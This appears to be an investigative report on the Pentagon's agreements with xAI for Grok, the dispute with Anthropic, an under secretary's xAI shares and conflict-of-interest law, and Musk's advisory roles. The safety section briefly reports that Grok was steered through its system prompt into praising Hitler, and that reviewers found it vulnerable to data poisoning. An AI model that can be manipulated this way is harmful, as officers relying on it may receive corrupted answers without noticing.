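Less is public about this agreement than about any of the others. Its text does not appear to be public, and it is not known which official approved it or whether the Pentagon invited other companies to compete. The Pentagon agreed to use Grok for classified work six months before ordinary staff could use it for unclassified work on GenAI.mil. A cautious buyer would normally begin with the less sensitive system, though there may be a technical explanation, since the networks are separate and far fewer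 people use the classified ones.

xAI was not to have the field to itself. In May the Pentagon announced a wider effort to put commercial models on its classified networks, where they would combine data and help commanders make decisions, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*. Officials have not said how much anyone uses Grok there.

### The strategy's rules for buying models

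Hegseth signed the AI strategy on 9 January 2026, after the Pentagon had made its July and December agreements with xAI, so its rules cannot explain why officials first chose the company. The rules could still have made officials more likely to choose xAI in later decisions, including the one on classified systems.

The memorandum published by the Department of War requires the AI office to arrange deliveries so that the military can have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. It makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. Google had the clearest advantage under this rule because its models were already running on GenAI.mil and needed only updates. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added two newer versions in April. xAI had no model on the site until the end of August.

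Officials do not seem to have required companies to supply their newest models. ChatGPT launched on GenAI.mil with GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI already had GPT-5.6 Terra and told DefenseScoop that the newer model would follow soon. The Pentagon did not say which version of Grok it had installed.

Another rule bars models with ideological "tuning" that gets in the way of "objectively truthful responses". Hegseth gave the AI office 90 days, until 9 April, to write benchmarks for objectivity, which would also become a primary criterion. Musk advertises Grok in much the same terms, but a fair benchmark might well have hurt it, because its worst episode, in July 2025, followed xAI deliberately changing it to steer its answers. Grok's result would depend heavily on who writes the test and which questions they include, and no benchmark appears to be public.

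In the rule that had the greatest effect, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military applications. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. AI companies commonly publish policies that forbid certain uses, and the Pentagon had accepted such limits only months earlier. OpenAI said all uses under its 2025 agreement had to be consistent with its own policies, which then prohibited the development or use of weapons.

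This rule helped any company that would accept the terms, including xAI as far as anyone knows. NOTUS reported that OpenAI reached a new agreement that allows lawful uses but keeps limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and some high-stakes decisions made without a human. OpenAI says it can enforce these limits through the contract and by running its models in the cloud, where it keeps control of its safety systems. The Pentagon would not say whether the same limits apply to ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. The rule evidently left OpenAI room to bargain, and Anthropic was the only company to lose its place.

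### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Hegseth's remark at Starbase about AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars" turned out to be aimed at Anthropic, which was then negotiating with the Pentagon.

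In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a "supply-chain risk", meaning a danger to national security. The Pentagon formally applied the label, then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all national security systems. Anthropic sued in March. In the last week of August a federal judge struck down the label and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. The judge called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless", according to DefenseScoop.

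Grok and ChatGPT went live days later, without Claude. SecureWorld (2026) suggested that the ruling might allow Anthropic to return. But removing the label does not by itself oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the disagreement over terms that began the dispute remained unresolved.

xAI clearly gained from Anthropic's troubles. It had one competitor fewer on GenAI.mil, and it reached its agreement on classified systems in the same month that Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude. But Google and OpenAI gained too, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon pushed Anthropic out to make room for Musk's company. xAI already had its place on GenAI.mil before the quarrel became public, next to a place that officials still meant to give Anthropic.

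The February agreement is harder to separate from the dispute. The Pentagon was about to remove one company's models from its classified systems and needed others to replace them. A supplier that raised no objections would have been attractive whoever owned it, which is an ordinary reason for choosing xAI. But the judge's finding of retaliation means the need for a replacement arose partly from unlawful conduct.

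### Grok's safety and security record

After an update on 7 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in some of its answers and called itself "MechaHitler". The Pentagon announced xAI's award one week later. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher, told DefenseScoop in comments republished by the AI Now Institute that xAI had caused the episode by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to push Grok towards a particular view. She was less worried about the offensive posts themselves than about how easily they were produced. If a company can steer a model's answers this way, an enemy who gains access to the model might do the same, and officers who rely on it may not notice.

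Other experts worried that the Pentagon was losing the people who would catch such problems. That September, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had cut the office that tests weapons and other systems under realistic conditions, and that it was unclear whether the AI office still had any staff working on responsible use. DefenseScoop also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed new safeguards because their models might soon help someone make biological or chemical weapons, but that xAI had mentioned nothing similar.

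In August 2025 the BBC reported that hundreds of thousands of private conversations with Grok had appeared in Google search results.

Ten days after the Starbase speech, The New York Times published researchers' estimates that Grok had produced more than three million sexualised images in a matter of days, including more than 23,000 of children. State attorneys general and several allied governments opened investigations. In the summer, a British Labour MP sued over explicit images of her, according to SecureWorld.

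These were failures of the public chatbot. The Pentagon uses a separate version, and its list of features for staff does not include making images. The scandal is weak evidence about whether Grok can summarise a logistics report, but it is relevant to whether xAI takes care before releasing a product. That matters to the Pentagon because it wants each new model within 30 days.

The most relevant warning came from a classified review of Grok by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the military's own. The Wall Street Journal reported on 27 February 2026 that the review had found security concerns that other models did not share. People who had examined Grok for the government also told the newspaper that it was more vulnerable than its rivals to "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts a model's answers by planting false or biased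 material in the data it draws on. A model that draws on posts from X, as the December agreement promised, would seem especially exposed.

According to the same report, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety problems. He then resigned, partly because he felt safety had become "an afterthought" in the department's push to expand AI.

The NSA's review is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problems were or whether xAI has since fixed them. The review's date is not public either. The newspaper's report appeared four days after news of the agreement on classified systems, so officials may have signed before they had the findings.

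The Pentagon has answered mostly in general terms. Officials say that having several suppliers keeps the military from depending on any one of them, and that each model on GenAI.mil is cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. When NOTUS asked which military tasks the tools might support, an official mentioned this clearance but did not address the tasks. xAI did not reply to DefenseScoop's questions in September 2025, and neither xAI nor SpaceX replied in August 2026.

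Gemini and ChatGPT had to reach the same clearance level, which partly resolves the critics' question about equal treatment. But the clearance mainly concerns how safely a system stores and handles data, and does not test whether a model's answers are accurate or how easily someone could manipulate them. No results of such tests appear to be public for Grok or its rivals.

### Is a weak product evidence of favouritism?

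Officials are not known to have rejected another company for faults similar to Grok's or smaller, so Grok's faults don't by themselves point to favouritism. The Pentagon expelled only one company, Anthropic, because of the limits it wanted on Claude's use, and nobody in the dispute argued that Claude worked badly.

The NSA's review comes closest to the evidence critics need, because it compares Grok with other models. If the newspaper's account is right and officials knew of the findings, someone decided that the Pentagon could accept a product riskier than its competitors. Musk's influence might explain that decision, but so might Hegseth's AI strategy. It put speed ahead of avoiding "imperfect alignment", so an official following it would have accepted Grok regardless of who owned it.

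The July 2025 award is harder to explain this way because the strategy did not exist yet. The AI office had three other companies on board, so it would have lost little by waiting a few weeks for xAI to account for the Hitler posts. Perhaps the paperwork was finished and nobody wanted to reopen it. Officials may also have thought that a $2 million prototype project was a sensible way to find out how bad the problems were. Still, the decision to go ahead that week is a better reason for suspicion than anything about how Grok later got onto GenAI.mil.

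The argument for having several suppliers supports adding a third or fourth company, but it doesn't show that xAI should be one of them. Few American companies make models of this kind, though, and after February the Pentagon was willing to use one fewer of them.

A waiver would be much stronger evidence than a fault. If the "barrier removal" team or another official excused xAI from a check that Google and OpenAI had to pass, the Pentagon should have a record of who asked for the exception and why.

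## The senior official who held xAI shares

Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies, owned a stake in xAI when the Pentagon made its first two agreements with the company. He sold it on 9 January 2026, three days before the Starbase speech, for at least five times the value he had disclosed the previous spring. Officials may legally own shares in a supplier, but it is a crime for them to take part in government business that affects those shares. Public information does not establish whether Michael took part in such business.

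### The shares and the dates

According to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, Michael disclosed in March 2025 that he held between $500,000 and $1 million of xAI through KQ Partners, and he later reported selling it for between $5 million and $25 million. The Guardian reported the sale in April 2026, based on his ethics filings.

Michael had spent most of his career in technology companies. He helped Uber raise nearly $15 billion before he left in 2017, and while there he joined the Defense Business Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026). In a letter of 2 March 2025, Warren (2025) told him she was concerned about his relationships with technology companies that might seek Pentagon contracts. The Senate later confirmed him as under secretary of defense for research and engineering by 54 votes to 43 (Edwards, 2025).

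| Date | Michael | The Pentagon and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Discloses the xAI stake; signs his ethics agreement on 20 March | No agreement yet |
| 14 May 2025 | Wins Senate confirmation | No agreement yet |
| 20 May 2025 | Takes office | No agreement yet |
| 14 July 2025 | Holds the stake | First agreement, worth up to $200 million |
| 18 December 2025 | Receives a certificate of divestiture for the stake | GenAI.mil agreement four days away |
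| 22 December 2025 | Holds the stake | Agreement to put Grok on GenAI.mil |
| 9 January 2026 | Sells the stake | Hegseth signs the AI strategy |
| 12 January 2026 | No longer holds the stake | Hegseth announces Grok, and Michael's wider powers, at Starbase |

### How much he gained

Officials report their holdings in broad brackets. Based on the two brackets, the stake's value rose by at least $4 million (from $1 million to $5 million) and at most $24.5 million (from $500,000 to $25 million), so it sold for between five and 50 times its disclosed value. IBTimes UK's headline figure of $24 million is close to the maximum, and the true amount could be far lower. Michael's profit also depends on what he originally paid, which is not public.

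Outsiders cannot narrow the range much. xAI was private and had no daily share price. An estimate would require knowing the number of shares, the price of each, and any cut KQ Partners took.

Published valuations of xAI make the figures more puzzling. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that investors valued xAI at $113 billion earlier in 2025 and at $200 billion that September. SpaceX's purchase in February 2026 valued it at $250 billion, according to Asplund's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*. A stake worth $1 million when xAI was valued at $113 billion would have been worth about $2.2 million at the $250 billion valuation, less than half of the lowest possible sale price.

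The most likely explanation is that Michael's first figure was based on an old price, perhaps what he paid when xAI was worth much less. Officials may estimate the value of an asset that has no market price. The figure may also be older than March, because President Trump nominated Michael on 20 January 2025 and nominees must file within five days of their nomination, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Types of Reports and Filing Deadlines*. But Michael could also have acquired more shares later, or the sale could have included something else that KQ Partners owned.

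Waiting probably made him money, whatever his reason, because he would have missed most of the rise in xAI's value during 2025 if he had sold when he took office. But he did not wait for the best price. He sold three days after xAI (2026) announced a $20 billion funding round and three weeks before SpaceX bought the company.

### What Michael promised before he took office

Michael set out how he would avoid conflicts of interest in a letter to the Pentagon's ethics lawyers, which the Office of Government Ethics (2025) published. He promised to sell 33 listed investments within 90 days of his confirmation, by 12 August 2025. The list includes shares in Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Tesla. He could keep some others, including shares in the AI search company Perplexity, if he stayed out of matters that affected them.

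The letter mentions neither xAI nor KQ Partners. That is odd, because Michael had disclosed the stake the same month and the letter covers some very unlikely conflicts. It lets him keep shares in Cohesity, for example, because the Pentagon saw only a remote chance that his duties would affect the company. Perhaps the lawyers missed xAI because he held it through another entity. They may also have seen little reason to worry about a company that had no Pentagon agreement, though the same was true of Perplexity.

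But the omission did not free him to work on xAI. In the letter he also promised to stay out of any matter affecting his own finances, and to consult an ethics official if a new conflict arose. He made another promise about M8 Enterprises, which would continue to hold his investments, and about its "underlying holdings". If KQ Partners was one of those holdings, that promise covered xAI without naming it.

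Because the list omitted xAI, he had no deadline for selling his shares. If the list had included xAI, he would have had to sell them more than four months before the GenAI.mil agreement, and the December part of the controversy would not have arisen.

### The criminal law on conflicts of interest

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that he knows will have a direct and predictable effect on his own finances. A prosecutor must prove each element, but does not have to prove that the official meant to help himself or made any money. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the violation was wilful.

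Michael's financial interest is the easiest element to establish. He reported the stake himself, so he knew about it. Holding it through KQ Partners makes no difference if he stood to gain when xAI's value rose. The law also attributes to an official the interests of his spouse, minor children and business partners, and of any organisation he helps to run.

A "particular matter" focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable group. A contract with a named company is the standard example, so both xAI agreements almost certainly qualify. Hegseth signed the AI strategy on the day Michael sold his shares, so Michael would have done any work on it while he still owned them. It is less clear that the strategy qualifies. Most of it concerns how the Pentagon runs itself, which is too broad to count. Its rules on what AI suppliers must accept in their contracts affect a much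 smaller group and might qualify, but their effect on xAI's value would be difficult to prove.

The two agreements' effect on Michael's finances is easier to prove, even though the sums were small for him. The effect must be direct, meaning closely linked to the government's decision, and predictable, meaning a real possibility and not a guess. An agreement to pay a company normally meets both tests for its shareholders, and the law sets no minimum amount. If Michael's shares were worth $25 million, the top of the range, he would have owned about 0.01 percent of a company worth $250 billion. His share of the full $200 million ceiling would then have been about $20,000, even if every dollar had been profit. The Pentagon had probably committed only about $2 million at the start.

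These figures weaken the idea that Michael would have steered an agreement to xAI for the contract money. The Pentagon's approval might have been worth more to him if it made xAI more attractive to investors, but that effect is harder to predict.

Any case would depend on whether Michael took part personally and substantially. Signing an agreement would count, as would recommending one, giving important advice about it, or closely supervising the people who negotiated it. Being in charge of the office that made the agreement would not be enough by itself.

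The evidence against Michael over the July awards is thin. He had been in office for less than eight weeks, and the AI office that made the awards did not report to him until that August. He could still have been involved, because the under secretary advises the defense secretary and his deputy, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Emil Michael*. But no published account describes him taking part in the decision.

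December raises more suspicion, because by then Michael had been in charge of the AI office for about four months and GenAI.mil was one of its most prominent projects. He is also known to deal with AI companies himself. In March 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026) reported that he had been negotiating with Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Ma (2026) related his own detailed account of the quarrel. He may well have dealt with xAI as closely, but this is an inference from his dealings with Anthropic, and he may have stayed away from xAI because he owned part of it.

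The talks with Anthropic had begun by the time of the Starbase speech. If Michael was conducting them before 9 January, he was bargaining with a direct competitor of a company he partly owned. That would look bad, but it would be a weak basis for a prosecution, because the Pentagon had not yet decided to drop Anthropic and any benefit to xAI was uncertain.

### Exemptions and waivers

The main exemptions would not have covered Michael's xAI shares. They apply to small holdings of publicly traded shares and most holdings in diversified mutual funds, but xAI was not publicly traded and his stake was not small.

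A waiver could have allowed Michael to work on matters involving xAI despite his shares. The Pentagon may grant one if it decides in writing, beforehand, that an official's financial interest is unlikely to affect the integrity of the work. It may weigh the holding against the official's total wealth, and Michael had dozens of other investments. But a waiver would have been difficult to justify for a stake worth millions in a company the Pentagon was negotiating with.

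No waiver for Michael appears to be public. The Office of Government Ethics publishes an index that has two entries for him, both for certificates of divestiture. The index lists waivers for some other officials, but the Pentagon could have granted Michael one that is not listed there.

David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI while keeping ties to his venture capital firm, did receive public waivers. According to Michigan Public (2025), Sacks said that the ethics office had approved them and that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Critics still saw conflicts of interest, but they could read and dispute the government's reasons for clearing him.

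If Michael had no waiver, his defence depends on recusal, which means staying out of a matter. He made a general promise to do so in his ethics letter. It is not known whether he told his staff to keep xAI matters away from him, or who decided them in his place. A written instruction to his staff from before July 2025 would be strong evidence in his favour, particularly if emails showed that they followed it.

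### What the certificate of divestiture did

A certificate of divestiture lets an official who has to sell shares because of a conflict of interest defer tax on any gain. The official must obtain the certificate before the sale and put the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. The tax is then owed when those investments are sold, rather than for the year of the original sale. The aim is to avoid penalising people for entering public service.

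If Michael's stake cost him about the value he listed in March 2025, he could have postponed roughly $0.8 million to $4.9 million in tax, at the top federal rate of 20 percent on long-term gains.

The index helps confirm the order of events. Michael's first four certificates are numbered 116 to 119 for 2025, and a later one is number 297. Five issued to another official, Stephen Miller, are numbered 174 to 178, and the signatures on the Office of Government Ethics' *Certificate of Divestiture* (2025) are dated 12 August. If the office numbers its certificates in order, Michael received his first four before that date, probably for investments on his 90-day list. Number 297 came later, which fits the reported date of 18 December for xAI.

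The certificate did not permit Michael to work on anything that affected xAI while he still owned the shares, and it could not excuse anything he had already done. The ethics office generally issues one only if a sale is reasonably necessary to comply with the conflict rules, so by 18 December officials had recognised that the stake was a problem. This may make Michael's position more awkward, because he would struggle to argue afterwards that nobody had warned him.

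The weeks before Michael got his certificate matter more than the four days between the certificate and the GenAI.mil agreement, which have attracted a good deal of attention. Officials were already planning to add Grok when GenAI.mil opened on 9 December, so most of the work on the agreement was probably done before he got the certificate. He must also have applied for it some time earlier. If he applied in the summer and the paperwork was slow, he looks like an official trying to comply. If he applied only when the Pentagon was about to sign, it is harder to see why he kept the shares so long.

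He took another 22 days to sell. That delay is not suspicious for shares in a private company, because a seller has to find a buyer and often needs the company's consent.

### Richard Painter's view and the Pentagon's reply

Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told reporters that the dealings sounded "pretty weird". He said no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official keep AI shares while working on AI, because the official would have "a very high chance of violating the criminal statute". He did not say that Michael had broken the law.

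Painter is right about the risk. Michael's job covered all of the Pentagon's AI work, so he would have had to stay out of choices among competing suppliers, as well as xAI's own agreements, to avoid matters affecting xAI. The Pentagon's lawyers evidently saw the same danger in his Alphabet and Microsoft shares, which they had him sell. But they let him keep a stake in Cerebras Systems, an AI chip company, on the understanding that he would stay out of matters affecting it. They therefore did not share Painter's view that an official in this post could hold no AI shares.

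Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations" and called any claim to the contrary false. The Pentagon did not answer specific questions, according to IBTimes UK. Parnell's statement may well be true, but he gave no facts to check it against. He did not say that Michael had recused himself from matters involving xAI, which would have been the simplest and most persuasive answer.

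### The unknown buyer

The buyer's identity matters because a private sale can hide a favour. If Musk, xAI or someone seeking Pentagon business overpaid for the stake, the excess would amount to a gift to a senior official, and possibly a bribe. There is no evidence that this happened. A sale to an unconnected investor at about the share price of xAI's January funding round would raise no such concern.

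xAI itself may have had a part in the sale, since many private companies can block a transfer of their shares or buy them first. In that case Michael would have needed a decision from a supplier in the same weeks that his department was making an agreement with it. The sale documents would show the price and whether xAI had to approve the buyer.

### Perplexity

Michael's other disputed holding was in Perplexity, a competitor of Anthropic. In March 2026 Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic's Rival* reported that he had a multimillion-dollar stake in the company while he was helping to drive the decision to blacklist Anthropic. Gizmodo, citing the investigative news site The Lever, put the stake at $2 million to $10 million when he took office and noted that he had served on Perplexity's board.

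The Pentagon's ethics lawyers had dealt with this stake openly. Michael's letter let him keep the shares but barred him from matters with a direct and predictable effect on them. The action against Anthropic probably had no such effect, because Perplexity had no direct contract with the Pentagon, according to Gizmodo, and was not an obvious replacement for Claude on military networks. Critics can reasonably object that an official leading a campaign against one AI company should not own part of another, but his stake is more a problem of appearances than a likely crime.

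Michael reportedly sold Perplexity shares in June 2026, about four months after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The sale reduced or removed his conflict of interest from then on, but does not affect whether he should have handled the dispute in February and March.

### Whether anyone is investigating

No investigation of Michael's xAI or Perplexity shares appears to be public. The Pentagon's inspector general could open one, and the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could still examine the December agreement until late 2030.

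Michael has kept his influence over AI companies. He sits on Trump's "super intelligence" task force and threatened to use export controls against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

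## Musk's influence on Pentagon decisions

Musk had no known government post when he introduced Hegseth at Starbase. He had advised President Trump until the end of May 2025, and in September 2026 Hegseth put him in joint charge of a Pentagon study of future weapons. Critics who say he shapes decisions from which his companies profit have their strongest case for those two periods and a much weaker one for January 2026.

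| Period | Musk's position | What he could affect | Main legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May 2025 | Special government employee, advising the president | Spending cuts, through DOGE and his access to Trump and Hegseth | The criminal law on conflicts of interest |
| 12 January 2026 | Private businessman, with no known post | Whatever he could persuade officials to do | Limits on lobbying by former officials |
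| Since 30 September 2026 | Joint leader of Project Meridian, legal status undisclosed | Recommendations on which weapons to develop | In dispute |

### Musk's government job in 2025

Special government employees face lighter ethics rules than regular employees, mainly on outside work, so Musk could keep running his companies. He could also file his financial disclosure confidentially, which kept outsiders from comparing his holdings with his government work. But section 208, the criminal law that Emil Michael had to obey, also applied to Musk, so he had to stay out of particular matters affecting SpaceX.

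In a February 2025 court filing, a White House official described Musk as a senior adviser with no formal authority to make decisions himself. That is a weak defence under section 208, because giving advice can count as taking part in a decision.

Whether Musk's advice to Hegseth was legal depends largely on how specific it was. Urging him to cut the whole budget by a tenth would probably have been legal, but telling him to cancel a rival's satellite contract might well have been a crime. There is no public evidence that Musk told him to cancel such a contract.

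### The Pentagon meeting of 21 March 2025

On 20 March 2025, The New York Times reported that the Pentagon would brief Musk the next day on its plans for a possible war with China. Trump and Hegseth denied it. Musk met Hegseth at the Pentagon on 21 March, and Hegseth said they had talked about innovation and efficiency. Musk called for the prosecution of whoever had spoken to the newspaper.

In April, Axios reported that officials had planned a China briefing and that Trump stopped it when he found out. If so, the newspaper was right about the plan even though, as the administration said, no such briefing took place. Trump's public comments fit this account. He said he would not show a war plan to a businessman and that Musk's business in China might make him "susceptible".

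A briefing would have created two conflicts of interest. Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai, which gives the Chinese government a way to put pressure on Musk. He would also have learned from a war plan which satellites, rockets and drones the Pentagon expected to need, information that SpaceX's competitors would not have had.

The White House had said Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict of interest. According to Axios, he did not, and the president had to step in. This is a good reason to doubt that the arrangement worked, but it is weak evidence that Musk influenced contracts, since nobody has shown that he asked Hegseth for anything on SpaceX's behalf.

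On 4 April, two weeks after the meeting, the Space Force awarded SpaceX $5.9 billion of launch work, which House Oversight Democrats cited in their 8 April letter about Musk's conflicts of interest. The Space Force had opened the competition in 2023, under President Biden, and awarded ULA about $5.4 billion in the same round, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks.

Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, is a better test of Musk's influence, because officials were deciding what to build while he was still in his post. Reuters reported in April 2025 that SpaceX was a frontrunner for part of the project, with Anduril and Palantir. Musk said the report was untrue. If SpaceX was pitching for the work, Musk had to stay out of the government's side of the decision, and it is not publicly known who made sure that he did.

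### What the law still barred in January 2026

Section 208 stopped applying to Musk when he left the government on 30 May 2025. A companion law, section 207, then limited his contacts with officials on behalf of others, including his own companies.

Section 207 permanently bars a former official from lobbying the government about a specific contract, or another matter with named parties, that he worked on personally and substantially. For contracts and similar matters that were only pending under his official responsibility during his last year in government, the ban lasts two years, which in Musk's case means until 30 May 2027. Former senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year, but this rule probably did not restrict Musk at Starbase, because he had worked for the White House rather than the Pentagon, and because the rule depends on senior pay and he reportedly took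 no salary.

The main limits on Musk's lobbying therefore depended on what he had done in office. He was largely free to ask Hegseth for launch contracts at Starbase if he had kept out of SpaceX's business while in government, as the White House maintained. But he could never lobby about a particular SpaceX contract if he had worked on it in office.

xAI's first agreement is a harder case. The Pentagon announced it in July 2025, after Musk had left, but a matter can begin before an award, once officials are dealing with a particular company. According to NBC's source, nobody considered xAI before March. Musk would have come under the permanent ban only if officials were already dealing with xAI by May and he took part on the government's side.

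Musk did not break these rules when he introduced Hegseth on stage, because he mentioned no contract. A private conversation during the factory tour could have broken them, depending on the subject, but neither man has fully described what they discussed.

Other laws partly address Senator Warren's worry about inside information. Former officials must not reveal a competitor's bid, or the government's assessment of it, before the contract is awarded, and they must continue to protect classified information. But Musk could return to SpaceX with a general sense of what the Pentagon wanted, as many former officials do when they join contractors.

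### "Already in government"

Musk probably held no government post in January 2026. *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026) describes the job Hegseth gave him that September as his first official role advising the administration since his quarrel with Trump. In the War Department transcript, Hegseth said "Elon" was among those "already in government". Taken literally, this would mean Musk held an undisclosed post, but Hegseth may have been thinking of DOGE or of informal advice.

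Informal advice is hard to regulate. Giving the president his opinions over dinner does not make a businessman a government employee, so the conflict-of-interest law does not apply to him.

By Hegseth's own account, Musk influenced his thinking. In the speech, Hegseth drew on Musk's management method and deferred to his views on long-range drones. Officials may take good ideas from a supplier, but these ideas overlapped with business that Musk's companies wanted. That same month, the Pentagon opened a $100 million competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that Musk's companies entered.

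The Defense Innovation Unit ran the six-month competition with a group under US Special Operations Command. Owen West, who had worked for DOGE, was appointed to lead the unit while it was judging Musk's companies. He arrived after the competition had opened, and there is no evidence that he favoured Musk's companies. Still, the Pentagon ought to be able to say whether he took part in choosing the winners.

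### The merger of SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX paid for xAI with its own shares, giving 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. The terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. After the deal, the same shareholders owned SpaceX, which hosted the Starbase event and supplies launches to the Pentagon, and xAI, which makes Grok.

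Musk was probably already considering the merger when he introduced Hegseth. Reuters found that companies were set up in Nevada for the deal on 21 January, nine days after the speech. It is not publicly known whether Hegseth knew about the merger.

If Hegseth knew about the merger beforehand, his puzzling remark about SpaceX as a partner in AI computing would make more sense. Musk's main stated reason for the merger was to put data centres in orbit, which would need both companies. But Musk had discussed that idea publicly in late 2025, so Hegseth could have learned of it without private knowledge of a deal.

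The merger also makes it easier to see that Musk's financial interest in the Pentagon is overwhelmingly in rockets and satellites, although Grok drew most of the criticism. The government, including NASA as well as the Pentagon, accounted for a fifth of the company's 2025 revenue, or some $3.7 billion, according to its share-sale filings. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million allowed under xAI's first agreement in a single year, that would have been only about 5 percent of the government total.

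### Project Meridian

Hegseth gave Musk a formal role on 30 September 2026. In a speech at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia, he announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the weapons and technologies the armed forces will need. Musk leads it with Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives. Emil Michael, who had owned part of xAI until January, oversees it for the Pentagon. The findings are due by 28 January 2027. Demarest reported that the Pentagon planned a public presentation and a classified report.

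The study's remit covers almost every kind of warfare, "from subterranean depths to the cislunar frontier", as quoted in *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cislunar space is the region between the Earth and the Moon, where SpaceX has commercial interests. Hegseth also announced a new command for autonomous warfare, Anduril's main field. In *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, Turse (2026) accused Hegseth of inviting conflicts of interest with both announcements.

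Hegseth told his audience that Meridian's members would work on "discovering, developing and fielding" weapons, not on producing more policy documents. In the memorandum that set up the study, he asked for "actionable solutions" that the Pentagon could start to develop and test. This brings the study close to decisions about what to buy, and McQue and Bowman pointed out that SpaceX and Anduril could both benefit.

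There is a reasonable case for asking Musk and Luckey for advice. Both have built companies that make military technology quickly, and Hegseth wants others to copy them. The Pentagon has also taken advice from technology executives before. Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which wanted government business.

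Musk and Luckey cannot award contracts through Meridian, and Hegseth can reject their proposals. But an adviser who helps define a problem can steer the solution towards what his company sells, and he learns early what the Pentagon is likely to want. Federal contracting rules generally bar a company from supplying a product if it wrote the specifications. A broad recommendation, such as buying many more satellites, would probably not trigger that rule.

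### The law on advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when a government agency sets up or uses an advisory group that includes outsiders. The agency must publish a charter, announce meetings, give the public access to meetings and records, and choose a "fairly balanced" membership. In *EPIC v AI Commission* (2020), Judge Trevor McFadden contrasted this law, which requires agencies to publish as the work goes along, with the Freedom of Information Act, which requires them to hand over existing records on request. He ruled that both laws applied to Schmidt's commission, despite its focus on AI and national security.

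The Pentagon could still keep much of Meridian secret. An agency may close meetings that deal with classified matters, and the public has no right to a classified report. But Meridian would need a charter, notice of its meetings and a balanced membership.

The law does not ban members with a financial interest. If Musk became a special government employee again, section 208 would restrict his advice, and the 120-day study would fit within the 130-day limit. The Pentagon could give him a written waiver if it decided that its need for his expertise outweighed the potential conflict of interest.

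### The lawsuit

Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, sued the Pentagon, Hegseth and Michael in federal court in Washington on 2 November. They say in their *Complaint* (2026) that Meridian had already met at least twice without satisfying the law's requirements for a new committee. They object that Musk and Luckey lead companies with a large stake in the outcome, and that no member represents concerns about the public risks of relying on AI in war. CREW adds in *New lawsuit challenges Hegseth’s illegal "Future of Warfare" committee* (2026) that more than a dozen other members have substantial financial interests in the recommendations.

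To bring the case, the groups must show that the Pentagon has harmed them. They say they would use the records the law entitles them to. POGO also says it has relevant expertise and a point of view missing from the panel. It cites the work of William Hartung, who accused Musk of a conflict of interest in 2025 and now works with POGO.

Before the suit, a Pentagon spokesperson told NPR that MITRE was responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applied safeguards against conflicts of interest, according to the Dispute Index's summary of the case, *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, one of which is to manage the study and write the final report. The Pentagon did not say whether Musk was a special government employee or a contractor. If he is a contractor, section 208 does not apply to him, and the public is relying on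 safeguards that MITRE has not described in detail.

The Pentagon can cite a precedent for arguing that Meridian is MITRE's panel. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the committee law did not cover a panel of experts that a private contractor had assembled for the Food and Drug Administration, because the agency had neither set up the panel nor controlled it.

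The known facts don't fit that argument well. Hegseth commissioned the study in his own memorandum and announced its leaders himself. They held their first meeting that day, two days before MITRE announced its part. In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), Scott Amey of POGO said the Pentagon was trying to present Meridian as "some kind of contractor-like service", which was not how the memorandum described it. The watchdogs seem to have the stronger case about who created the panel. It is less certain who controls it, because MITRE's instructions are not public and may give MITRE the final say over the report.

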